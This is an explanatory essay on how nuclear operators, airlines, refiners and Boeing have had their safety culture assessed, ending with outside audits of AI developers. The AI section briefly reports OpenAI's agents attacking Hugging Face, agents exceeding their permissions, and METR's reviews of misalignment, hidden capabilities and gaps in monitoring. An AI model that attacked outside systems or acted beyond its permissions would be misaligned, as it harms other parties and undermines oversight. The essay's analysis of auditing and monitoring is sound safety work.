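The International Atomic Energy Agency, which published INSAG-4, also assesses safety culture if a country invites it. Its specialists use documents, interviews, observation, focus groups and a survey. They describe what they found before comparing it with the agency's standards, so that they don't simply look for what the standards mention. The agency's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report on an invented plant, groups respondents by department, type of work and whether they supervise others.

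Using several methods helps expose contradictions. If most people agree in a survey that anyone can stop an unsafe job, but nobody in a focus group can remember anyone doing so, the assessors can ask why and watch what happens when a job goes wrong. But the agency can only advise, and a government that expects an embarrassing result may not invite it.

### Survey scores at 63 plants

INPO surveyed plant workers in the summer of 2010. About 48% of those invited took part, rating statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's nuclear plants, and compared each site's average score on 60 statements with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

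| Measure (higher is worse) | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Findings about failures to identify and fix problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in the water | −0.27 | −0.45 |
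| Human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with 13 of the 22 results (11 measures in each of two years). Chance alone would produce about one. This is much stronger evidence than Payne and colleagues found at chemical sites, and it concerns how well people ran the reactor rather than how often they were injured. Staff injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year.

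The survey is still a weak forecasting tool, since a correlation of −0.27 means that it accounts for only about 7% of the variation between plants in the next year's unplanned shutdowns. Some results also changed from year to year. Plants whose staff rated their training highly tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the link had almost vanished by 2011 (−0.09). Statements about personal responsibility were the least useful. Nearly everybody agreed that safety was their responsibility, with an average of 6.5 out of 7, and the answers were only weakly related to how the plant performed.

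Morrow and colleagues did not test whether adding the survey results improves a forecast based on a plant's past record, so plants that were in trouble before the survey could account for some of the link between its results and plants' 2011 records. The study also did not include a serious accident. The researchers say that no established score separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

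### Do plants police each other because they share the costs?

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant can ruin the business of all the others. The Three Mile Island accident brought stricter rules for every reactor in the country. American law also requires the owner of every large reactor to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor if an accident at any plant causes more harm than that plant's own liability insurance covers.

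Sharing costs doesn't automatically make anyone safer. Suppose 20 bus companies agree to split the cost of every crash equally. Each now pays only a twentieth of the cost of its own crashes, so it has less reason to look after its brakes. But it also pays a twentieth of everyone else's, so it has a reason to check their brakes. The agreement helps only if the companies can inspect each other and put pressure on the careless ones, which is what INPO does for nuclear plants. (A nuclear operator also keeps a strong reason to look after its own plant, because an accident could destroy a reactor worth billions.)

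Peer pressure may not be enough, though. According to Rees, INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the chief executive soon retired. This fits Hausman's view that a profit-seeking owner looks after a reactor best when a regulator can close it.

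INPO's contribution is hard to measure. American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and owners improved their equipment. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants without peer review to compare them with.

Secrecy probably makes the reviews more honest, because visiting engineers can write more bluntly and managers can admit more if they don't expect the report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such information. The secrecy isn't complete, since NRC inspectors can review INPO's assessments under an agreement with INPO.

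But secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing whether INPO's grades predict trouble, and people who live near a plant can't find out if its grade is poor. NRC (2020) put several INPO evaluations from the early 1980s online, including a 1982 evaluation of Browns Ferry in Alabama. The plant's owner shut all three of its reactors over safety problems in 1985, so researchers can now check what INPO noticed beforehand. Publishing every evaluation after ten years would solve part of the problem by letting researchers do this for the whole industry. The delay would reduce the risk of embarrassing people who still work at the plant.

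### Less inspection since 2025

In 2024 and 2025 Congress and President Trump told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed cutting the list of 23 underlying causes to three broad areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and willingness to raise concerns. NRC staff also considered dropping the tags and relying more on INPO, but wanted to keep a way to spot cultural problems early. The commissioners approved the shorter list in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also decided that several white findings together would no longer put a plant in category 3, and that a white finding would not count if the plant had discovered the problem itself.

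The shorter list should save inspectors from long arguments about which cause to choose. Rewarding plants for finding their own mistakes is also sensible, because it gives them a reason to look. The change to white findings is harder to defend. McKenna's review had recommended letting the NRC assess safety culture earlier, in category 2, when a plant's problems warranted it. Now a plant can collect white findings without reaching the category where such an assessment was an option. The NRC's regional heads can order a special inspection after a safety-culture complaint, but they are not required to.

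*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, February 2026) proposed cutting routine inspections by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245 at a typical site with two reactors. The commissioners approved a reduction of that size in March, according to *NRC adopts ROP updates* (Nuclear News, 2026). The staff had wanted to stop routine team inspections of how plants find and fix problems. The commissioners kept them, but every three years instead of every two, and with teams of two people instead of four. They went further than the staff in cutting engineering inspections. Engineering will get about 58 hours of team inspection a year instead of 280, based on figures in King and in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy).

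The argument for these cuts is that plants have improved. King reports that events that could have led to serious accidents fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. In March 2026 the NRC had no reactors in categories 3, 4 or 5. These figures are much better evidence than a lack of accidents. But the plants improved under the old inspections, which may have contributed, and King acknowledges that the NRC could take longer to notice early signs of decline.

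The NRC will also have less information about safety culture. Since 18 May 2026, inspectors have not had to report every performance deficiency as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Deficiencies that aren't reported as findings get no tag. Suppose one plant makes careless mistakes twice as often as another, and inspectors tag an average of 14 a year at the first and seven at the second. If the numbers vary at random around those averages, the worse plant will have more tags in about 92% of years. If inspectors tag only half as many mistakes at both plants, the figure falls to about 82%.

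The cuts reduce the hours for checking for corrosion from boric acid, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse. This may be reasonable, since many plants have fitted new reactor lids with more resistant nozzles. The NRC plans to review the new programme by December 2028, but a slow decline could easily take longer than that to show up.

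## How aviation and oil refining assess safety culture

Airlines put trained observers in cockpits to study flights on which nothing goes wrong, in addition to studying mistakes. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, learn about a plant mainly from its mistakes.

### Watching ordinary flights

A line operations safety audit usually covers a few hundred ordinary flights over a month or two. Observers, many of them pilots at the same airline, sit in the spare cockpit seat and record threats, errors and the crew's responses. A threat is a complication the crew did not cause, such as a thunderstorm. If a controller changes the runway ten minutes before landing and the first officer enters the wrong altitude in the rush, the observer records both events, who noticed the mistake and whether it had any consequences.

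Psychologists at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s, because official check flights revealed little about everyday flying. Pilots follow the rules when their licence is at stake. Before an audit, the airline and the pilots' union agree that nobody will be punished for what an observer sees, and any crew can refuse to carry an observer. The observers' notes contain no names or flight numbers. Outside analysts usually hold the notes, and managers and pilots see only the combined results.

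Robert Helmreich, who led the Texas group, reported in 2000 that more than half of the errors in its audits were deliberate departures from the rules, but that only about 2% of those had consequences. Errors caused by a lack of skill or knowledge were much rarer, but about two thirds of them had consequences. The rule-breaking is still a concern, because a crew that skips a checklist and nearly always avoids consequences comes to believe the checklist is unnecessary, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings.

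Continental Airlines held audits in 1996 and 2000. After the first, it trained pilots to expect threats and catch each other's errors. The second found about 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's test for a stable descent to the runway. The audit and training may not explain all of that drop, because Continental was changing in many other ways in those years and nobody compared it with an airline that had no audit.

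Pilots may fly more carefully when an observer is sitting behind them. Supporters of cockpit observation reply that observers still see plenty of rule-breaking, so crews can't be on their best behaviour all the time. The small number of flights observed is a more serious limit. If a dangerous situation arises on one flight in 10,000, an audit of 300 flights has only about a 3% chance of including one. Observers also see only what happens in the cockpit, so an observer on ValuJet Flight 592 would not have known about the oxygen generators in the hold.

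### Telling NASA about near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national scheme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

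People who file reports describe in their own words what happened and why. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the writer with questions, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA doesn't learn who wrote a report unless it describes an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

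If the analysts spot an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or someone else who can fix it, such as the airport when a sign is confusing. They also put many reports in a public database, which accident investigators and researchers use. Britain set up a similar scheme in 1982, and NASA now runs one for American railways.

However, NASA can't make anyone act on a report. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain told ASRS that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report had no visible effect before the second crash.

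The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Pilots send in far more than mechanics do, partly because the FAA is more likely to catch a pilot's mistake, which makes its promise of leniency more valuable to pilots. A rise in reports can even be good news, if workers are reporting a larger share of the problems they come across. Boeing (2025) announced that reports through Speak Up, its internal system for raising concerns, rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024. That could mean workers reported a larger share of problems (for example, 32% instead of 10%), or that they reported the same share but came across 3.2 times as many.

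### Why Texas City looked safe

Oil refiners long relied on a simpler measure, the number of workers injured. In 2004, the injury rate at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was the lowest in the site's history and about a third of the average for American refineries.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments indicated that the level was falling. The liquid spilled out of an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire and exploded. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had allowed close to the stack. None of those killed were involved in the restart.

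The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found many warnings that the injury rate had not reflected. The liquid in the tower had risen too high during most restarts over the previous five years. In 1999 BP had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. Three workers had died at Texas City in 2004, the same year its injury rate reached a record low.

A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major accident rises, because the rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches and leaves out fires and leaks that hurt nobody. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Its managers spend more on handrails and gloves and less on testing alarms, so injuries fall to 14 and the chance of an explosion rises to 5%. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 a year to 0.75.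 But there is a 95% chance that no explosion happens that year, and the managers can then report a 30% drop in injuries.

In late 2004 the manager of BP's Texas City refinery hired a consultancy, Telos, to study the site's safety culture. Telos surveyed more than 1,000 people and interviewed more than 100. The consultants reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real to so many hourly workers. Workers also blamed accidents on production pressure and understaffing.

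Unlike the survey at Snorre Alpha, the Telos survey clearly showed serious danger. But the refinery had not fixed the problems when the explosion happened only two months later.

### The Baker Panel

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. BP agreed and asked former US secretary of state James Baker to lead the panel. The other ten members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, a union safety official and the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

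The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, from refinery operators to BP's senior executives. They held public meetings near the refineries, and technical consultants examined how each site inspected and maintained its equipment. The panel also wrote its own questionnaire and received more than 7,000 responses from employees and contractors. The questionnaire's statements concerned process safety, such as how the refinery dealt with alarms and overdue inspections, rather than slips and falls.

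The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It found weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, including overdue tests of important equipment. Managers generally rated their refinery's safety higher than operators and maintenance workers did. Cherry Point, in Washington state, had the strongest culture. The survey was large enough for the panel to compare jobs and sites, which would have been hard with interviews alone.

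One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP track process safety directly, for example by counting leaks, fires and overdue inspections. The Chemical Safety Board asked the whole industry to do something similar, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for it. This is probably the most useful result of the Texas City investigations, because small leaks are common enough to count and are much more closely related to explosions than minor injuries such as sprained ankles are.

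BP also accepted an independent monitor, who reported to its board on the refineries' progress for five years. But in 2009 the workplace safety regulator OSHA proposed a fine of $87 million, then a record, because it thought BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City as it had promised after the explosion. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The blowout suggests that BP had not applied the lesson widely enough, but it doesn't show that the panel's advice failed at the refineries, which were all the panel had looked at.

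### What Boeing's managers and staff each believed

Congress ordered an expert panel review after the two MAX crashes, and the panel started work in March 2023, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys from Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, including with Boeing and FAA staff. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

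The panel described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. After the MAX crashes, Boeing had created a board safety committee, a chief aerospace safety officer and the Speak Up system, and it called these efforts a "safety journey". Many employees knew little about them, and people in every kind of job doubted that they would last. Even some managers were barely aware of the dashboard Boeing used to track its safety goals.

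The panel repeatedly asked for evidence that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, and thought that what it received did not live up to the company's claims. It calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. That is hard to square with a policy that called safety the company's "top priority". (Boeing changed that wording to "safety is our foundation" in August 2023, while the panel was at work.)

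Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought staff treated the interviews as an audit. People in that position usually say less, so the criticism they did offer deserves more weight.

The report is much less precise than the Baker Panel's. It refers to "many" employees or "a majority" without giving percentages, and it doesn't explain how the panel chose whom to interview, so a later panel would find it hard to measure whether anything had improved. The panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative, and advised Boeing to survey its safety culture regularly and bring in outside assessors.

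### Doubts about retaliation

Boeing wanted staff to report hazards through Speak Up, but employees told the panel that they didn't trust it to keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager. This can be quicker, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded these reports or that anyone followed them up. Boeing could also ask managers to investigate reports from their own teams, even if those managers decided the teams' pay, promotion and discipline. Some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because of this.

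Boeing had given its authorized representatives, who approve work on the FAA's behalf, more protection by separating their administration from its design engineers and appointing an ombudsperson to advise them. But the company could still retaliate through their salaries or layoff rankings. Some said that their bosses had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others still reported to their old supervisors despite the reorganisation.

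The panel found evidence that retaliation was possible and that some employees feared it, but it did not establish how often retaliation happened. Fear alone can do harm, because a mechanic who expects trouble will keep quiet about a missing bolt even if her manager would have thanked her for reporting it.

The panel was still meeting weekly in September 2023, when workers in Renton closed a door plug without its bolts. It criticised complicated procedures that kept changing and warned that experienced staff were leaving, two of the weaknesses behind that mistake. But its report came out seven weeks after the plug blew out. The panel wrote that problems with Boeing's aircraft that became public during its work had "amplified" its concerns, so the report might have been milder if the plug had blown out a few months later.

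### How the two panels compare

| | Baker Panel | Boeing expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None: a federal board asked and BP agreed | A 2020 act of Congress |
| Members | 11, appointed by BP | 24, selected by the FAA from groups named in the act |
| Access | Staff and records at five refineries | Staff at six sites, and records under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Main evidence | Its own survey and more than 700 interviews | Other people's surveys and more than 250 interviews |
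| Follow-up | A monitor reporting to BP's board | The FAA tracks each recommendation |

The law gave Boeing little choice about having a review, but it didn't give the panel better evidence. Boeing marked its documents as proprietary, and the non-disclosure agreements kept the panel from publishing their contents or using assistants to search them. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the panel's conclusions. BP could have refused to have a panel, but once it had publicly agreed, obstructing one led by a former secretary of state would have been embarrassing.

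It's unclear which panel was more independent. BP picked and paid the people who would judge it, yet their report was harsh. Boeing had no seat on its panel, but the members included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, staff from airlines that buy its aircraft, and representatives of unions that bargain with it. One of the academics, Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. These members had reasons to favor different conclusions, which is some protection against bias. The FAA manager's position was the most awkward, because part of the panel's job was to judge how well the FAA worked with Boeing.

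Neither panel had the power to issue orders. In Boeing's case, the FAA used its own authority to give the company 90 days to produce a plan addressing the findings of the panel and of a separate FAA audit. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024, according to the US Department of Transportation. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that in September the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one, including its own work on the nine addressed wholly or partly to the FAA, but the statement did not list which were complete.

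Boeing has made some of the changes. People who use Speak Up can now follow their report's progress on a private dashboard, which addresses the panel's complaint that staff often never heard what had happened to their reports. Boeing says it has also strengthened confidentiality, but finding out whether employees believe this would require asking them.

### The second review of Boeing

In June 2025, at the end of its door-plug investigation, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had not found risks in advance. It added that the system could not work well without accurate, continuing data about the company's safety culture (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to comprehensively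 review the safety culture in Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FAA had convened this panel. The NTSB can't compel the FAA to act. The NTSB monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years, according to the agency's *Safety Recommendations*.

Two other inquiries could be mistaken for this review, but neither is an independent assessment of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA examined Boeing's production and quality systems for eight months before it restored the company's authority to certify new aircraft in July 2026 (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). The decision covers all of Boeing's 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened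 an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

Boeing's own surveys are more recent than the panel's evidence. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that the company's culture was improving in some areas but still needed work in others. These surveys are no substitute for an outside review, and employees who are proud of their company may still be afraid to report a problem.

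The FAA has returned authority to Boeing without the culture review that the NTSB asked for. The production indicators the FAA monitors depend on what workers write down, and the earlier panel found that some Boeing staff were afraid to report safety concerns.

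## Outside assessments of AI developers

No outsider appears to have published a study of an AI developer's safety culture like the Baker Panel's study of BP. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that they knew of no such assessment, and there was no public sign of one by early December. Outsiders have mostly judged developers' models and documents, which reveal little about safety culture, such as whether a tester who asks for two more weeks of testing would get the time.

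### Grading companies on what they disclose

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published documents, test results, news reports and a questionnaire it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades.

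Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both C) and Meta (D+). The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got failing grades.

Only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. They scored 1.83 on average, on a scale that goes up to 4.3, while the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's grade directly, because it leaves the experts with less evidence and because answering is itself one of the 37 factors they consider.

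The Index comes closest to assessing safety culture when it covers whistleblowing. The experts looked at how much of its whistleblowing policy each company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Nearly half of the questionnaire's 34 questions concern whistleblowing, but they were answered by the companies rather than by their employees.

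The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and in the month the Index came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs that the public didn't know about. The Index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before it used them widely. This advice was sensible and addressed roughly the right problem, but people who rely on disclosures can't discover that a company is ignoring a warning.

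### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has seen much more of what happens inside developers. Its most detailed published reviews concern Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on eight main claims, one of which is that the models probably don't have strong abilities that they can hide. None of the claims is about whether staff have enough time or feel able to object.

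Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

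Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who read only a report about models can find weak arguments in it, but they can't find problems that its writers left out or didn't know about.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a workspace, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

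In November 2026 METR published two reports that drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but the redactions made its reasoning harder for readers to check.

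In 2026, METR also reviewed how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found gaps. This review comes closer to judging the organisation, because people decide what to monitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

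METR's harsh comments in October suggest that these ties have not silenced it, though an evaluator without them might have been harsher. The point about access is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't remove its supervisors. He also wants the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. If they do, METR could start to assess how Anthropic works as well as how its models behave.

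### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks a company's best-known system and assumes that the others are equally safe. The attack on Hugging Face six months later is a good example, because an auditor who had checked only ChatGPT would have missed the research model mainly responsible.

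They propose four levels of assurance. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between what documents describe and what people do |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some inner workings of the main systems, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
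| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading companies. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first level 1 audits. In January they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 with enough investment.

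A full assessment of safety culture appears only at level 3. At level 2, auditors would interview staff to compare real decisions with official policy, which could reveal a habit of cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment of slow-changing things such as culture once or twice a year. They discuss access to models in much more detail than methods for assessing culture.

There is little reason to wait for level 3, because most of its difficulty comes from tracking every model and every large use of computing power. An assessor doesn't need that tracking to ask engineers whether anyone listens to them, and the Baker Panel did its assessment without any new technology.

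The shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than money. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR and other evaluation groups, which would get more work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to be careful with their claims about demand, but it doesn't affect whether the warning about portfolio blindness is correct.

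### Who will choose the White House's auditors?

The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September have now agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, list them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how and when it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.
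- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A level 2 audit takes months, so in January the board committees will have at most a quick level 1 audit to read. The phrase "model safety" suggests that auditors will focus on models, although a company could ask its auditor to look at more.

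The companies hire the auditors, so each can choose its own and will presumably pay the bill. A bus company that can choose between two brake inspectors, one of whom fails twice as many buses as the other, can get a lenient inspection without bribing anyone. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the result, but they accept that an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. They list other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend none because there is so little evidence of how well they work. At level 3, they would not let the audited company pay at all.

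California's law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their reports on new models, but it doesn't require an outside audit. It does more to support confidential reporting, because it protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report concerns and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports.

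The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which generally requires independent outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The code also asks developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". It suggests that one sign of this is an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. This is the closest either set of rules comes to a culture assessment, but a developer can run the survey itself and keep the results private.

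Congress is considering stronger rules. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two other bills would rely on independent organisations instead of government evaluators.

### Which methods outsiders have tried

Nuclear operators, airlines and refiners have used six main methods to assess safety culture. AI developers have seen parts of most of them.

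| Method | Tried at AI developers? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | No published outside survey of staff | The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their policies |
| Observation | Just beginning | METR staff work inside Anthropic but have published nothing on its culture |
| Confidential reporting | Only within companies | California requires an anonymous internal channel |
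| Peer review | Only of models | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Regulatory inspection | Only of models | British and American government institutes test some models before release |
| Independent panels | Only from outside | Seven experts graded companies for the AI Safety Index |

A shared reporting scheme like NASA's would fill one of the biggest gaps. In October the White House task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a company can report only what its managers know about, and engineers may not tell them about every near miss.

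### A culture assessment for one developer

Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. A regulator, or a board committee that doesn't include the chief executive, chooses the outside assessors and sets their fee in advance. At least one assessor has evaluated culture at a reactor or refinery, and another has worked at a different AI developer.

Assessors could start by drawing 12 decisions at random from the past year's launches, large training runs and restarts after a fault. Without random selection, the company might offer its best examples and critics its worst. The assessors would then read the messages and talk to the people involved to find out whether anyone asked for more time and what happened. If managers had overruled a serious safety concern in one decision out of five, a sample of 12 would have about a 93% chance of including at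 least one such case.

The outside assessors would also survey all 2,000 employees, interview some of them, and sit in on launch meetings. The survey could include a blunt question, such as "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself this year?"

The 40 testers would be easy to identify, especially if only three of them work on biological weapons. Assessors could protect them by having each tester toss a coin in private before answering. Testers who get heads answer yes, and the rest answer truthfully. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes is true, but the assessors can estimate the true share by doubling the share of yeses and subtracting one. This estimate is imprecise for a small team. If 12 of the 40 testers (30%) had kept quiet, it could easily be anywhere from 4% to 56%. With 400 people, it would usually fall between 22% and 38%.

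Interviews are therefore a better way to learn what the testers think, and the assessors could publish survey figures only for larger groups. They could also ask the same questions at all the large developers and publish one combined result for their safety testers.

Trade secrets are less of a problem for a culture assessment than for a technical one, because the assessors need to know how people made decisions rather than how the model works. They might need to know, for example, that a tester asked for two more weeks and got two days. The messages they read will still contain many technical details. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. The contract should let the company remove technical secrets from the published report, but not findings about how people made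 decisions. If the two sides disagree about a passage, someone outside the company should decide.

Developers also reorganise quickly. After a large transfer of staff like Anthropic's in November, a report on a department may describe a group that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse when the facts behind them change. Findings from a culture assessment might lapse when the head of safety testing leaves or the testing team loses a fifth of its members. A short quarterly survey would help show whether a reorganisation had made people more reluctant to speak up.

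The hardest problem is finding out whether the survey scores reflect actual safety, because AI developers have no long record of accidents to compare them with. Comparing developers won't work because there are only six, so a correlation between scores and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Morrow and colleagues found nothing close to that across 63 nuclear sites. Comparing 50 teams inside one developer is more promising, since a correlation of about 0.28 would be enough. The assessors could count how often each team's agents exceed their permissions or measure how long its alerts go unanswered. They should take these figures from automatic logs where possible, not from the teams' own reports, and compare teams that do similar work, since some jobs produce more alerts than others.

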